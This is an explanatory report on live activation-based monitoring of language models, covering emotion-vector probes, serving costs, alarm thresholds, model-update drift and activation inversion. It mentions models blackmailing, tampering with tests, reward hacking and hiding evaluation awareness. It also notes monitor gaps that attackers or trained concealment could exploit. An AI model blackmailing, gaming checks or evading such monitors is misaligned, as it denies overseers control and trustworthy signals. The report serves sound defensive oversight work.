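The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rather than those of the model that answers users. Llama runs alongside that model as a "sidecar" and processes the same messages. A sparse autoencoder breaks the sidecar's activations down into 32,768 features. A simple classifier then uses these features to label each token as part of a name, an address, another kind of personal data, or none of these.

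For privacy reasons, the companies trained the probes on synthetic messages and had to test them on real ones to find out how well they worked. Probes on the autoencoder's features generalized to real messages much better than probes on the raw activations. This surprised the researchers, because most earlier work had found no such advantage. They suggest that the advantage may come from a larger difference between training and real data, or from the many Japanese messages.

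Reading the sidecar's activations also worked far better than prompting it. The probe's F1 score, which combines how many items a method finds with how often its detections are right, was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same model. Llama's activations evidently contained much more information about personal data than its answers did. However, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found at least as much of the personal data in real messages as the best probe did, and Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice for some uses. The main advantage of probes is that a company can add new ones to the same sidecar without affecting those already in use.

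This arrangement suits detecting personal data, which is in the message no matter which model reads it, but it would suit emotion monitoring less well. A sidecar could probably recognise that Kyle Johnson's plea was desperate, but it would have to infer from the text alone what the answering model was about to do. The proposal to monitor emotion vectors depends on the possibility that the answering model's activations contain information missing from its text, so the monitor has to read those activations.

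### Internal readings in system cards

Developers also read activations to study a model before they release it. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, contain several examples, some of which involve emotion vectors.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured signs that the model recognised an evaluation without saying so, and tried suppressing the internal representations involved. It also searched training transcripts for signs that the model was aware of the grader but had not said so. Peiris notes that the model's system card describes using emotion vectors, autoencoder features and "activation verbalisers" to study episodes of misbehaviour. Such investigation happens after the event, when analysts already know which transcripts are interesting.

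One of the methods is closer to routine monitoring. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page from the third-party summary of the card, describes an automated pipeline that flags reinforcement learning transcripts using a 99th-percentile cutoff. If the cutoff is calculated from the same transcripts, the pipeline will flag about the same share however well or badly the model behaves. That would help reviewers decide what to read first, but it wouldn't measure how much had gone wrong. The pipeline also runs on training transcripts, not on conversations with users. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.7 presents this kind of analysis as an established method.

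An activation verbaliser describes the activations at a single token in ordinary language, which might avoid the need to choose a list of emotions or other concepts in advance. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and its descriptions can be made up. *White-Box Interpretability* explains that Anthropic therefore treats a concept as solid evidence only when it appears consistently across several positions in the text.

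The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic trains a related tool, a natural language autoencoder. One part translates activations into text, and another tries to rebuild the original activations from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that preserve information, but a human reader may still misunderstand them. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

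Other monitoring at Anthropic during or after use seems to rely on what models write and do. Anthropic's risk report from early 2026 lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and automatic offline monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The offline checks happen after the session, so they could not interrupt a model mid-task. The headings for these measures don't mention activations.

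The Mythos Preview card comes closest to describing emotion monitoring in deployment. One section covers emotion probes, which Anthropic ran on prepared questions about the model's circumstances. Another covers "apparent affect" in training, in deployment and in conversations with simulated users. *Section 5*, from the same third-party summary, lists "affect monitoring in deployment" under self-reports and behaviour, along with interviews and tests of the model's preferences, and lists emotion probes as a separate source of evidence. This suggests that Anthropic looked for signs of emotion in what the deployed model wrote and used the probes elsewhere, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

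In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed live emotion probes as something developers could use, not as a system Anthropic was already running. These documents don't establish whether Anthropic or any other developer has since begun monitoring emotion vectors live.

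## Can activations be read fast and cheaply enough?

Computing an emotion reading takes almost no computation compared with running the model. The harder parts are getting the activations out of the software that serves users and responding before someone sees the text or an agent does something irreversible.

### Scoring is cheap, storage is not

Suppose that a model has 100 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) and that its residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token. Projecting those numbers onto one emotion vector takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. For all 171 vectors at one layer:

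scoring = 2 × 8,192 × 171 ≈ 2.8 million operations per token

A common rule of thumb puts the model's own work at two operations per active parameter:

model = 2 × 100 billion = 200 billion operations per token

The monitor therefore adds about 0.0014%. Scoring every layer of an 80-layer model would add about 0.11%. By contrast, a second language model of similar capability that read everything could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues report that their Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared them with.

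Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the same model produces:

| What the operator keeps | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| The 171 scores from one layer | 342 bytes | 342 MB |

A service handling a billion tokens a day would accumulate about 16 TB of activations a day from a single layer. Most operators could store the scores but not the activations used to compute them.

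This matters when someone develops a better probe. Stored scores allow only a limited kind of rescoring. If the new direction is a weighted sum of the old vectors, the operator can calculate its reading from the old readings:

h · (Σ cᵢ vᵢ) = Σ cᵢ (h · vᵢ)

h stands for the activations and the cᵢ for the weights. Any part of the new direction outside the span of the 171 vectors is lost. If Peiris is right that emotion vectors miss much of what drives behaviour, the lost part may be what the operator most wants.

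The operator could instead run the stored text through the model again, but this requires the same version of the model, permission to keep the text, and roughly the full 200 billion operations per token. As a precaution that uses fewer resources, the operator could keep the activations from a small random sample of conversations. Keeping activations only from conversations that raised an alarm would leave out every case the old probe missed, and a new probe needs to be tested on those cases.

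Storage also affects how developers train probes. For probes that read one layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, because this makes it much faster to try new designs. Anthropic's researchers, whose probes read every layer and would need far more storage, recommend generating the activations during training instead.

### Getting activations out of a serving system

Commercial servers have to keep expensive chips busy, and the techniques they use for this make monitoring harder than in a research script, which can run one conversation at a time and copy whatever it needs.

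The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, so a block of activations contains rows from different conversations. The monitor has to track which row belongs to which request, or it will flag the wrong user. The server's GPUs also replay a recorded sequence of operations, called a CUDA graph, to avoid waiting for instructions from the CPU. Monitoring code written in ordinary Python can interrupt this replay and slow down the whole batch.

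Large models run on several chips, each of which may hold only some of the layers or some of the numbers within a layer. Splitting a layer is a fairly minor problem for a linear probe, because each chip can multiply its own numbers by the matching part of the emotion vector and the server can add up the results.

Probes miss some tokens when the server reuses earlier computations. If thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt, the server can process the prompt once and store the keys and values that later tokens need. It doesn't recompute the residual stream for the prompt in each new request, so a probe has no activations to read for those tokens. An operator could save the probe's result along with the keys and values, but would have to recalculate it after changing the probe.

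Many servers also use a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The monitor must read the main model, since the draft model has different activations. It must also discard readings for proposed tokens that the main model rejects, or it could raise an alarm about words that never appear in the answer.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a system that deals with several of these problems. A developer marks a point in the model with two lines of code. When the computation reaches that point, the GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory. This copying is part of the recorded GPU sequence, so it happens without interrupting the replay. A separate process moves the copies to the computer's main memory in the background, then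 uses a list of request and token numbers to sort them by conversation. If the model is split across chips, each chip runs its own copy of DMI-Lib and labels its records so that an analyst can join them later.

In tests with stored prompts, capturing activations with DMI-Lib slowed models of 4 to 14 billion parameters by 0.4% to 6.8%. Capturing the same activations with PyTorch's standard hooks, which researchers often use, slowed them by 34% to 60%. Splitting the 14-billion-parameter model across up to four GPUs made little difference to DMI-Lib's overhead.

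Yu and colleagues report an average overhead of about 6% for live requests under moderate load. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. An existing plug-in for the same server software took 10 to 15 times as long as the unmonitored server to produce a first token, even at one request per second.

These low figures hold only while the link between the GPU and main memory can keep up. In a test that only processed prompts, which produces activations fastest, capturing data at 325 points increased running time by 575% to 726%. When the link is overloaded, DMI-Lib can either slow the model or leave some requests unrecorded. In one test, leaving requests unrecorded cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. That may be acceptable for research, but a safety monitor that skips some conversations at busy times has a gap that an attacker could look for.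 An operator could use DMI-Lib's option to prioritize certain requests, such as those from agents that can send email.

An emotion monitor should send much less data over the link than these tests did, since it needs only one layer and can compute its scores on the GPU. In the example above, exporting 171 scores would move about 1/48 as much data as exporting that layer's activations. In the model that Yu and colleagues checked, reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical, whereas reading some parts of the attention calculation changed it slightly.

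The results do not yet show that DMI-Lib can support a live monitor in a large commercial service. Yu and colleagues suggest using it to stop malicious exchanges early, but in their demonstrations they use it to study attention patterns and train smaller models. Moving data in the background protects the model's speed, but a score computed in main memory may then arrive several tokens late. The largest model they tested is also far smaller than the one in the example.

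### Updating a score with each token

A monitor that reads an answer as the model writes it needs a new score after every token. This is easy with a single emotion vector, because each token's score is a separate projection. The attention-weighted probes in the Gemini study seem harder to use this way, because they average over all the tokens so far. Recalculating the average each time would take a million steps at the millionth token, and about 500 billion steps in total for a million-token text.

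Kramár and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running total. If a(n) is the weight of token n and s(n) is its score, the monitor needs to keep only the total weight Z(n) and the current average S(n). When the next token arrives, it computes:

Z(n + 1) = Z(n) + a(n + 1)

S(n + 1) = S(n) + [a(n + 1) / Z(n + 1)] × [s(n + 1) − S(n)]

For example, suppose the first two tokens each have a weight of 1 and a score of −1, so their average is −1 and their total weight is 2. If the third token has a weight of 8 and a score of 10, the total weight becomes 10 and the new average is −1 + 0.8 × 11 = 7.8, the same as averaging all three tokens from scratch. The monitor can then discard the third token's activations.

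The weights are exponentials and can become too large for the computer to represent, so the monitor stores the logarithm of Z. A probe with ten heads needs to store only 20 numbers, however long the text is. The version that takes the maximum of rolling means also has to store values for the last ten tokens, which comes to roughly 200 numbers for ten heads. This small state would also help with the serving problems above, because a server could save it with a reused prompt or restore an earlier copy when the main model rejects a draft token.

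With the update, a finished probe takes few resources to run on long texts, but training one on them still takes many. Training repeatedly compares the probe's scores with the correct labels, so the activations have to be available each time. For texts of up to a million tokens, the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, and the researchers had to keep swapping data in and out. Training cost 22 times as much as on short texts.

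The best probes trained only on short texts performed about as well, so better design made most of that expense unnecessary. This may not carry over to emotion monitoring, because desperation that builds over hours of failed coding may not occur in short examples, whereas an attack request can be as recognisable in a short prompt as in a long one.

### Spending more computation on harder cases

A linear probe does the same amount of work for every request, whether the case is obvious or not. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add further stages that run only when the earlier ones are unsure. Their classifier takes the average activations z for a prompt and computes:

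P(z) = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

The first part, b + w · z, is an ordinary linear probe. The remaining terms run from k = 2 to 5, with 64 learned patterns uₖᵣ at each level. The k = 2 terms let the classifier respond to pairs of activations, so one activation might count as evidence of harm only when another is also high. Higher levels let it respond to larger combinations.

The researchers train each level and freeze it before adding the next, so the classifier still works if it stops early. After each level, the classifier converts its score to a probability p that the prompt is harmful, and stops if p ≤ τ or p ≥ 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops at p = 0.97 but computes another level at p = 0.6.

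The full classifier had an F1 score of 88.5% for detecting harmful requests in prompts processed by Gemma 3 27B, compared with 86.9% for the linear probe. The full classifier has 1,381,889 parameters and the linear probe has 5,377. Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full classifier while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. At the best layer for each of four models, the full classifier's advantage over the linear probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points.

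The computation saved by dynamic monitoring matters less than the parameter counts suggest. Running all five levels once on an averaged prompt takes about 1.4 million multiplications, about the same as scoring a single token against 171 emotion vectors, so a developer could run the full classifier every time. Dynamic monitoring saves much more when the later stage is a language model, as in the cascades at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Oldfield and colleagues suggest combining the multi-level classifier with such a cascade. The extra levels might then settle some cases that would otherwise go to the language model.

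In emotion monitoring, the higher levels might detect a lasting emotional state, if one exists in the nonlinear form that Sofroniew and colleagues considered possible. But Oldfield and colleagues worked mainly on harmful prompts, and a more flexible probe could also overfit more easily.

### When an alarm comes in the middle of an answer

Each pass through the model produces both the activations the probe reads and the next token, so if the probe runs on the GPU, the server can have the score before it shows that token. Smoothing the scores adds a small delay. A 16-token average, like the one in Anthropic's weapons probe, covers about a tenth of a second at 7 milliseconds per token.

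The second check takes longer. If a language model needs one second to review a flagged conversation, the monitored model can write about 140 more tokens in that time. An operator has three main ways to deal with this:

| Response | Who waits | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause until the check finishes | Only users whose conversations are flagged | The rest of the answer and the next action |
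| Hold back the latest text in a buffer | Everyone, at the start of each answer | The display of text still in the buffer |
| Check after the answer | Nobody | Later harm only |

Pausing suits agents best, because most of the serious harm happens when they use a tool. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading rose while the model was still reasoning in its scratchpad. The server could let the model finish drafting the threat and hold the email until the check was complete. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and the monitor flags 5.5% of them, the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons probe passed on. With one-second checks, the session would take 11 seconds longer, which few users would notice in a long coding task. But human review could keep a paused agent waiting for hours, occupying memory on the server.

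Buffering suits ordinary chat, where the text itself may be harmful. A buffer of 140 tokens would delay the first words by about a second and then release text at the normal speed. If the check takes longer than the buffer allows, the server has to pause or let some unchecked text through. For an agent, buffering text does nothing unless the server also delays the agent's actions.

Checking activations afterwards is enough when the operator wants to improve training, look for signs of distress in a sample of conversations, or find accounts that repeatedly misuse the model. It can't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a database. But a check after each turn might still stop a slow failure like Qwen's, in which the "task badness" reading rose several turns before the tampering.

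Even if the server computes a probe's score quickly, the probe may not be able to raise a reliable alarm early in an answer. Kramár and colleagues did not investigate whether their methods could flag an answer partway through. Anthropic's weapons probe does this, but harmful instructions become easier to recognise as the model writes them. An emotion monitor has to warn before the model writes anything harmful.

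### Who can read the activations?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a probe to it. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text and keep the activations on their own servers. A business that builds an agent on Claude or Gemini therefore can't check the model's activations for desperation, and an outside researcher can't verify a developer's claims about its readings. A sidecar like Rakuten's would read the activations of a different model, not those of the model running the agent.

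A developer could send the scores to its customers along with each answer. Businesses could then set their own alarms, but attackers could also rewrite a prompt until its scores looked normal. Giving selected auditors access to the probes instead would reduce this risk.

Sharing or storing activations creates a privacy problem because they can reveal the user's text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard language models, different prompts almost certainly lead to different activations at the last token. The proof assumes random starting weights and ordinary training, and it doesn't cover some engineering choices, such as rounding numbers to fewer bits. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

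Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to recover text from one layer's activations. It works from left to right, because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. SIPIT tries possible first tokens until one produces the stored activations at that position, then does the same for the second token with the first in place, and so on. The attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in the text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering text from only the final token's activations to future work.

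Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested SIPIT's published code on GPT-2, a small older model. The code recovered all 100 ten-token prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own, slower method recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts and showed which attempts had failed without access to the original text, so an attacker would know which recovered messages to trust.

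At that speed, recovering a conversation of 1,000 tokens would take about 11 minutes. Each guess would probably take more computation on a much larger model, and Słowikowski and Majewski used short prompts, so their results don't show how well recovery works on long conversations. These attacks also require the model's weights, so an outsider who stole only the activations of a closed model couldn't carry them out, but an employee or intruder with access to both the weights and the activations could. It is safest to assume that stored activations need the same protection as the conversations they came from.

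Stored scores reveal less than activations, but they aren't necessarily anonymous. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and 171 two-byte scores can hold 2,736 bits. Someone with the model's weights might be able to recover text by matching scores the way SIPIT matches activations, although neither study tested this. Even if no text is recovered, a high "desperate" score on a user's own messages can be sensitive, as in the conversation about an overdose.

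Live monitoring doesn't require storing activations. The server can compute the scores, act on them and delete the activations immediately, perhaps keeping only the highest score from each message. But the operator would then have little data for finding out what an earlier probe had missed.

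## How should alarms be set, checked and kept valid?

Anyone who runs a live monitor has to choose an alarm threshold and a response to alarms, then check that both still work when the model or its users change. Harmful conversations are rare, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, and the miss rate is hard to measure.

### Why most alarms would be false

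Suppose that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and that 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and they are probably generous to an emotion vector. Each day the monitor raises:

true alarms = 100 × 90% = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If h is the share of conversations that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false positive rate, then:

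P(harmful | alarm) = hc / [hc + (1 − h)f]

Because harmful conversations are so rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false positive rate than on the catch rate. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations instead of 90, 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half its alarms to be real while it catches 90, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless conversations.

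A second check, as in the cascades that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, helps a great deal. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Probe and second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The same, if the second check keeps 20% of false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |

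The last row shows why the 1% may be too low. An operator might measure that rate on harmless conversations in general, but the second check receives only those the probe has already wrongly flagged. A thriller in which a cornered character threatens a colleague could easily trigger both. For comparison, Anthropic's two-stage weapons system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 conversations a day here.

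On harmful conversations, by contrast, shared mistakes mean that the second check discards fewer true alarms. If it would miss the same ten conversations as the probe, it keeps all 90 true alarms instead of 81. It still can't recover those ten, because the probe doesn't pass them on.

Language models seem to share weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, while a language model judged its answers for cheating. By the end, that judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training had dropped by 30% to 34%. A probe may therefore complement a language model better than a second language model would, which fits Anthropic's finding that its probe and its text classifiers disagreed relatively often.

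### Watching many vectors, many times

Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors, and an operator might be tempted to set an alarm on each. If every alarm had a false positive rate of 0.1% and they were all independent, the share of harmless conversations that set off at least one would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁷¹ ≈ 16%

That is about 1.6 million false alarms a day. The real figure would be lower because the vectors are not independent. For example, "afraid", "scared" and "terrified" will often be active together. If the 171 vectors behaved like ten independent groups, they would flag about 1% of harmless conversations, which is still 100,000 a day.

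An operator can control the total with a joint threshold. For each vector i, take the conversation's highest smoothed reading rᵢ, subtract the average μᵢ for harmless conversations, and divide by their standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest zᵢ exceeds a single threshold T, which the operator sets so that only 0.1% of harmless conversations trigger an alarm. Setting T this way accounts for the correlations between the zᵢ without having to estimate them.

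Watching more vectors requires a higher threshold to keep the false positive rate the same. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, and one vector catches 90% of harmful conversations at T = 3.1. With 170 independent and uninformative vectors added, T has to rise to about 4.4 to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, and the catch rate falls to about 50%. It would be better to watch a few vectors that predict misbehaviour, or a weighted sum of all 171. A weighted sum could also give "nervous" a negative weight, since low readings were the warning sign in the blackmail tests. But an operator would need many labelled cases to learn 171 weights without overfitting.

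Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely over a session. If a monitor checks an agent before each of 200 tool calls, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless sessions will trigger at least one. The operator should therefore set the threshold using the false alarm rate over whole sessions of realistic length.

### Setting the threshold

An operator can estimate the false positive rate from unlabelled traffic because almost all of it is harmless. In the example, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about one that is harmful. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise about 100 alarms on that sample, and the count would usually fall between 80 and 120.

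The sample has to come from the traffic that the monitor will check. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos then tried the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, depending on the model.

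The false positive rate varied just as much. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If 1% of the 10 million daily conversations were of this kind, and the probe flagged 35% of them, it would raise 35,000 false alarms a day from those conversations alone. For an emotion monitor, the equivalent cases would include fiction, crisis conversations and translations of distressed letters.

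Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary short prompts and short attacks, then measured errors on each of nine separate test sets to avoid overstating how well the thresholds worked. Four of these sets contained kinds of data, including long attacks and existing jailbreaks, that appeared in neither the training data nor the threshold data. An operator of an emotion monitor could similarly report false alarms separately for fiction, therapy-like conversations and long coding sessions, because one average would hide a bad result for any of them.

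### Why the miss rate is hard to know

Misses produce no alarm, so someone has to find them another way. In the example, a reviewer reading conversations at random would have to read about 3 million to find 30 harmful ones. An operator will therefore usually test the monitor on a small set of known cases.

Suppose it catches 27 of 30. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. This comes from the Wilson formula, with p = 0.9, n = 30 and z = 1.96:

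[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

On a day with 100 harmful conversations, the monitor might miss anywhere from 3 to 26 on average. With 270 catches out of 300, the interval for its catch rate narrows to between 86% and 93%. Even 30 catches out of 30 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 10%.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent and resemble real ones. Running the blackmail test 300 times on six prompts gives much closer to six independent cases than to 300, at least for readings taken before the reply.

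Comparing two sources of evidence can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the monitor finds 90 harmful conversations, user reports reveal 60, and 54 are on both lists. The monitor has caught 90% of the reported cases, so if the two sources are independent, the total is about:

N = (90 × 60) / 54 = 100

The two lists contain 96 different conversations, which leaves about four that neither source found. But if both sources tend to find the same obvious cases, the overlap will be larger and the formula will underestimate how many conversations they both missed. With 58 on both lists, for example, it gives a total of 93, even if the true number is still 100.

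How well staged cases represent real ones depends on what the monitor is for. Testers trying to get weapons information out of a model write much the same kind of prompts as real attackers, although a determined attacker may be more inventive. Model misbehaviour is harder to stage. Researchers who steer a model towards desperation create the reading that the monitor is supposed to detect, and if they write a dramatic scenario instead, the model may recognise it as a test.

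Staged cases are weak evidence of the catch rate in deployment, but they are useful for checking that the whole system works, from a high reading through the second check to stopping the email. They can also show whether an update has broken a monitor.

Wong and colleagues came closer to natural misbehaviour by letting it emerge in training without prompting the model to cheat. In one of their tasks, a model that wrote short biographies learned to earn more reward by inventing facts. Their probe for invented facts caught 68% of the cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model trained. Some of the drop may have come from using the probe's output to train the model, so the gap might not be the same in an ordinary deployment. If it were, an operator who expected to miss 32 of 100 harmful conversations a day would miss about 70.

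### What an alarm should trigger

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. If p is that probability, B is the benefit of responding to a real alarm and C is the cost of responding to a false one, a response is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the example, B has to be at least 111 times C for the probe alone, but only about 1.2 times C after the second check. The first alarm can therefore justify a minor response, such as running the second check, while a confirmed alarm can justify a much more disruptive one.

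| Response | Main cost when the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Log the score | The operator keeps sensitive information about a harmless conversation |
| Run a second check | Computation and a short delay |
| Send it to a human reviewer | Staff time, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Pause the model | Delay, which may be long if a person has to decide |
| Steer towards calm | The user gets a different and possibly worse answer |

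If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every alarm from the probe alone would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the alarms that remain after the second check would take about four people. Reviewers who found only one real case in every 112 alarms might also start to dismiss them without reading them properly.

Pausing is safest just before an action that the model can't undo. A pause halfway through a series of database changes could itself cause damage. In the overdose conversation, a pause for human review could delay the help that the user needed. An operator should test each response on conversations like this before making it automatic.

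Steering towards calm is the most tempting response because it reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5. It is also the only response in the table that changes what the model computes. Its known side effect is increased sycophancy, which also rose with steering towards "happy" or "loving". Sofroniew and colleagues measured sycophancy with scenarios in which a user objects to an earlier answer and the model can defend it or give in.

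A false alarm could therefore make the model worse at telling people they are wrong when they need to hear it. Some gloomy readings accompany good behaviour. In another of the researchers' tests, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because the model understood them better. After post-training, the "gloomy" and "weary" readings were higher than in the original text predictor, and the model expressed concern about the user's isolation more directly. Lowering those readings might undo some of that improvement.

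Peiris also objects that calming the model may change its tone but not its plan, if emotion vectors only partly capture the situation that drives its behaviour. Peiris cites the desperation experiments as an example, but they found the reverse, since steering increased cheating and left the tone composed. The results from calming the model also count against the objection, at least for the behaviours that Anthropic tested. The objection remains plausible for concealment, for which nobody has published an equivalent test.

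Steering also makes the monitor harder to interpret. Subtracting the "desperate" vector lowers the "desperate" reading whether or not the model has given up its plan, so a lower reading isn't evidence that the steering worked. The operator would have to check what the model does next.

A direction that detects a state well may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment. The best probe differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference between average activations, and Anthropic built its emotion vectors from such differences. If the same is true of emotions, the published vectors may suit steering better than alarms, and a separately trained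 probe might detect desperation more reliably.

### When the model changes

Developers update their models often, and an update can affect a monitor in two ways. The direction that represents a concept may rotate, so the old vector measures the concept less accurately. Or the direction may stay the same while typical readings rise or fall, so the old threshold is too low or too high.

Even a modest shift in typical scores can substantially change the number of false alarms and the catch rate. Suppose again that scores follow bell curves and that the threshold gives a 0.1% false positive rate and a 90% catch rate. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 48,000 a day. If it lowers them by the same amount, the catch rate drops to 78%, though the fall in false alarms to under 2,000 a day could look like an improvement.

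Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors on Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. They assumed the vectors kept their meaning and did not measure whether the directions had moved. Readings from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The changes caused by post-training correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt.

That similarity is useful because an operator can correct a consistent shift by remeasuring typical readings and moving the threshold. But the changes were somewhat larger on challenging prompts, so a correction based on ordinary traffic would be too small in the conversations where alarms matter most. The 0.90 also doesn't establish that the "desperate" direction still represented desperation. If the model's direction for desperation had rotated, readings along the old direction might still have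 changed similarly on both kinds of prompt.

Tests on other probes suggest that a model update often degrades a probe's direction less than its threshold. Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of the model it came from: the developer's chat version and a version that had learned to reason from text written by a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROCs changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest and 0.053 on OR-Bench.

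A simple calculation explains part of this. If the two classes of prompt form round clouds of equal size, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, so a large rotation can do little harm. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula gives for their angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to what the probes read.

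At the default threshold, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts flagged rose from 29–42% in the original models to 38–68% in the reasoning models. The AUROC changed little, so an operator who checked only that would have missed the increase.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to adopt 30 different personas. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models pointed in almost the same direction as the original probe (cosine similarity of about 0.97), but the original probe's average score fell from −0.891 to −1.242. If we read those scores as log-odds, that is a fall in probability from about 29% to 22%.

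Moving a probe to a separately trained model is harder, because the two models' activations have no shared coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map between models, then used the map to translate probes, which kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. If the new model's own probe were right 90% of the time and guessing were right 50%, a translated probe would be right about 82% to 86% of the time. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, translated steering directions kept less of their effect than the probes did, so an alarm might still work in the new model when the calming response did not.

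How well a probe transfers between models also depends on the kind of text. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code or identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the larger model fixed this, so a company that monitors coding agents would have particular reason to retrain its probes rather than transfer them.

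None of these tests involved emotion vectors, and none compared a model with a compressed copy of itself. Tsatsos ran the largest models at reduced precision, but did so for both the originals and their successors, so the effect of reduced precision remains unknown. The missing comparison matters in practice because many companies compress models to serve them more cheaply.

A developer can fairly easily re-extract emotion vectors for a new model version by running the same stories through it, but validating them is harder. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely uses blackmail in the scenario researchers used on the earlier snapshot, so that scenario would provide few harmful runs for testing a new threshold. As models improve, developers will have to keep finding situations where the models still fail.

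Readings can also shift when only the users change, for example after a company adds a fiction-writing tool. The daily number of alarms gives some warning of this. If 10,000 alarms are expected and conversations are independent, the total usually varies by about 100 by chance, so a jump to 12,000 needs an explanation. But if the number of harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200, the monitor would raise only 90 more alarms, which is within the normal variation. The operator would notice the doubling only by tracking confirmed cases.

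### Should developers train on the readings?

Sofroniew and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor that detects desperation to reward a model for staying calm, partly because a model trained to suppress emotional expression may only learn concealment. A model without any negative emotion representations might also fail to recognise a situation that should concern it. The researchers suggest instead training models to report emotional considerations in their reasoning, or choosing pretraining text with more examples of healthy responses to adversity.

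That warning mainly concerns penalising what the model expresses. Rewarding or penalising the internal readings themselves is more controversial, and some AI safety researchers call it "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep these readings as a test that the model has never trained on. A low deception score is informative if nobody has trained the model to produce one. After such training, it might mean that the model is honest or only that it has learned to score well.

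Neel Nanda's 2026 post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* argues for studying the technique. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Wong's co-authors, points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for a model's actions but forbidden for its activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify internally, such as that the model shouldn't behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. He doubts that these tools yet work well enough as tests to be worth protecting whatever the trade-offs, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

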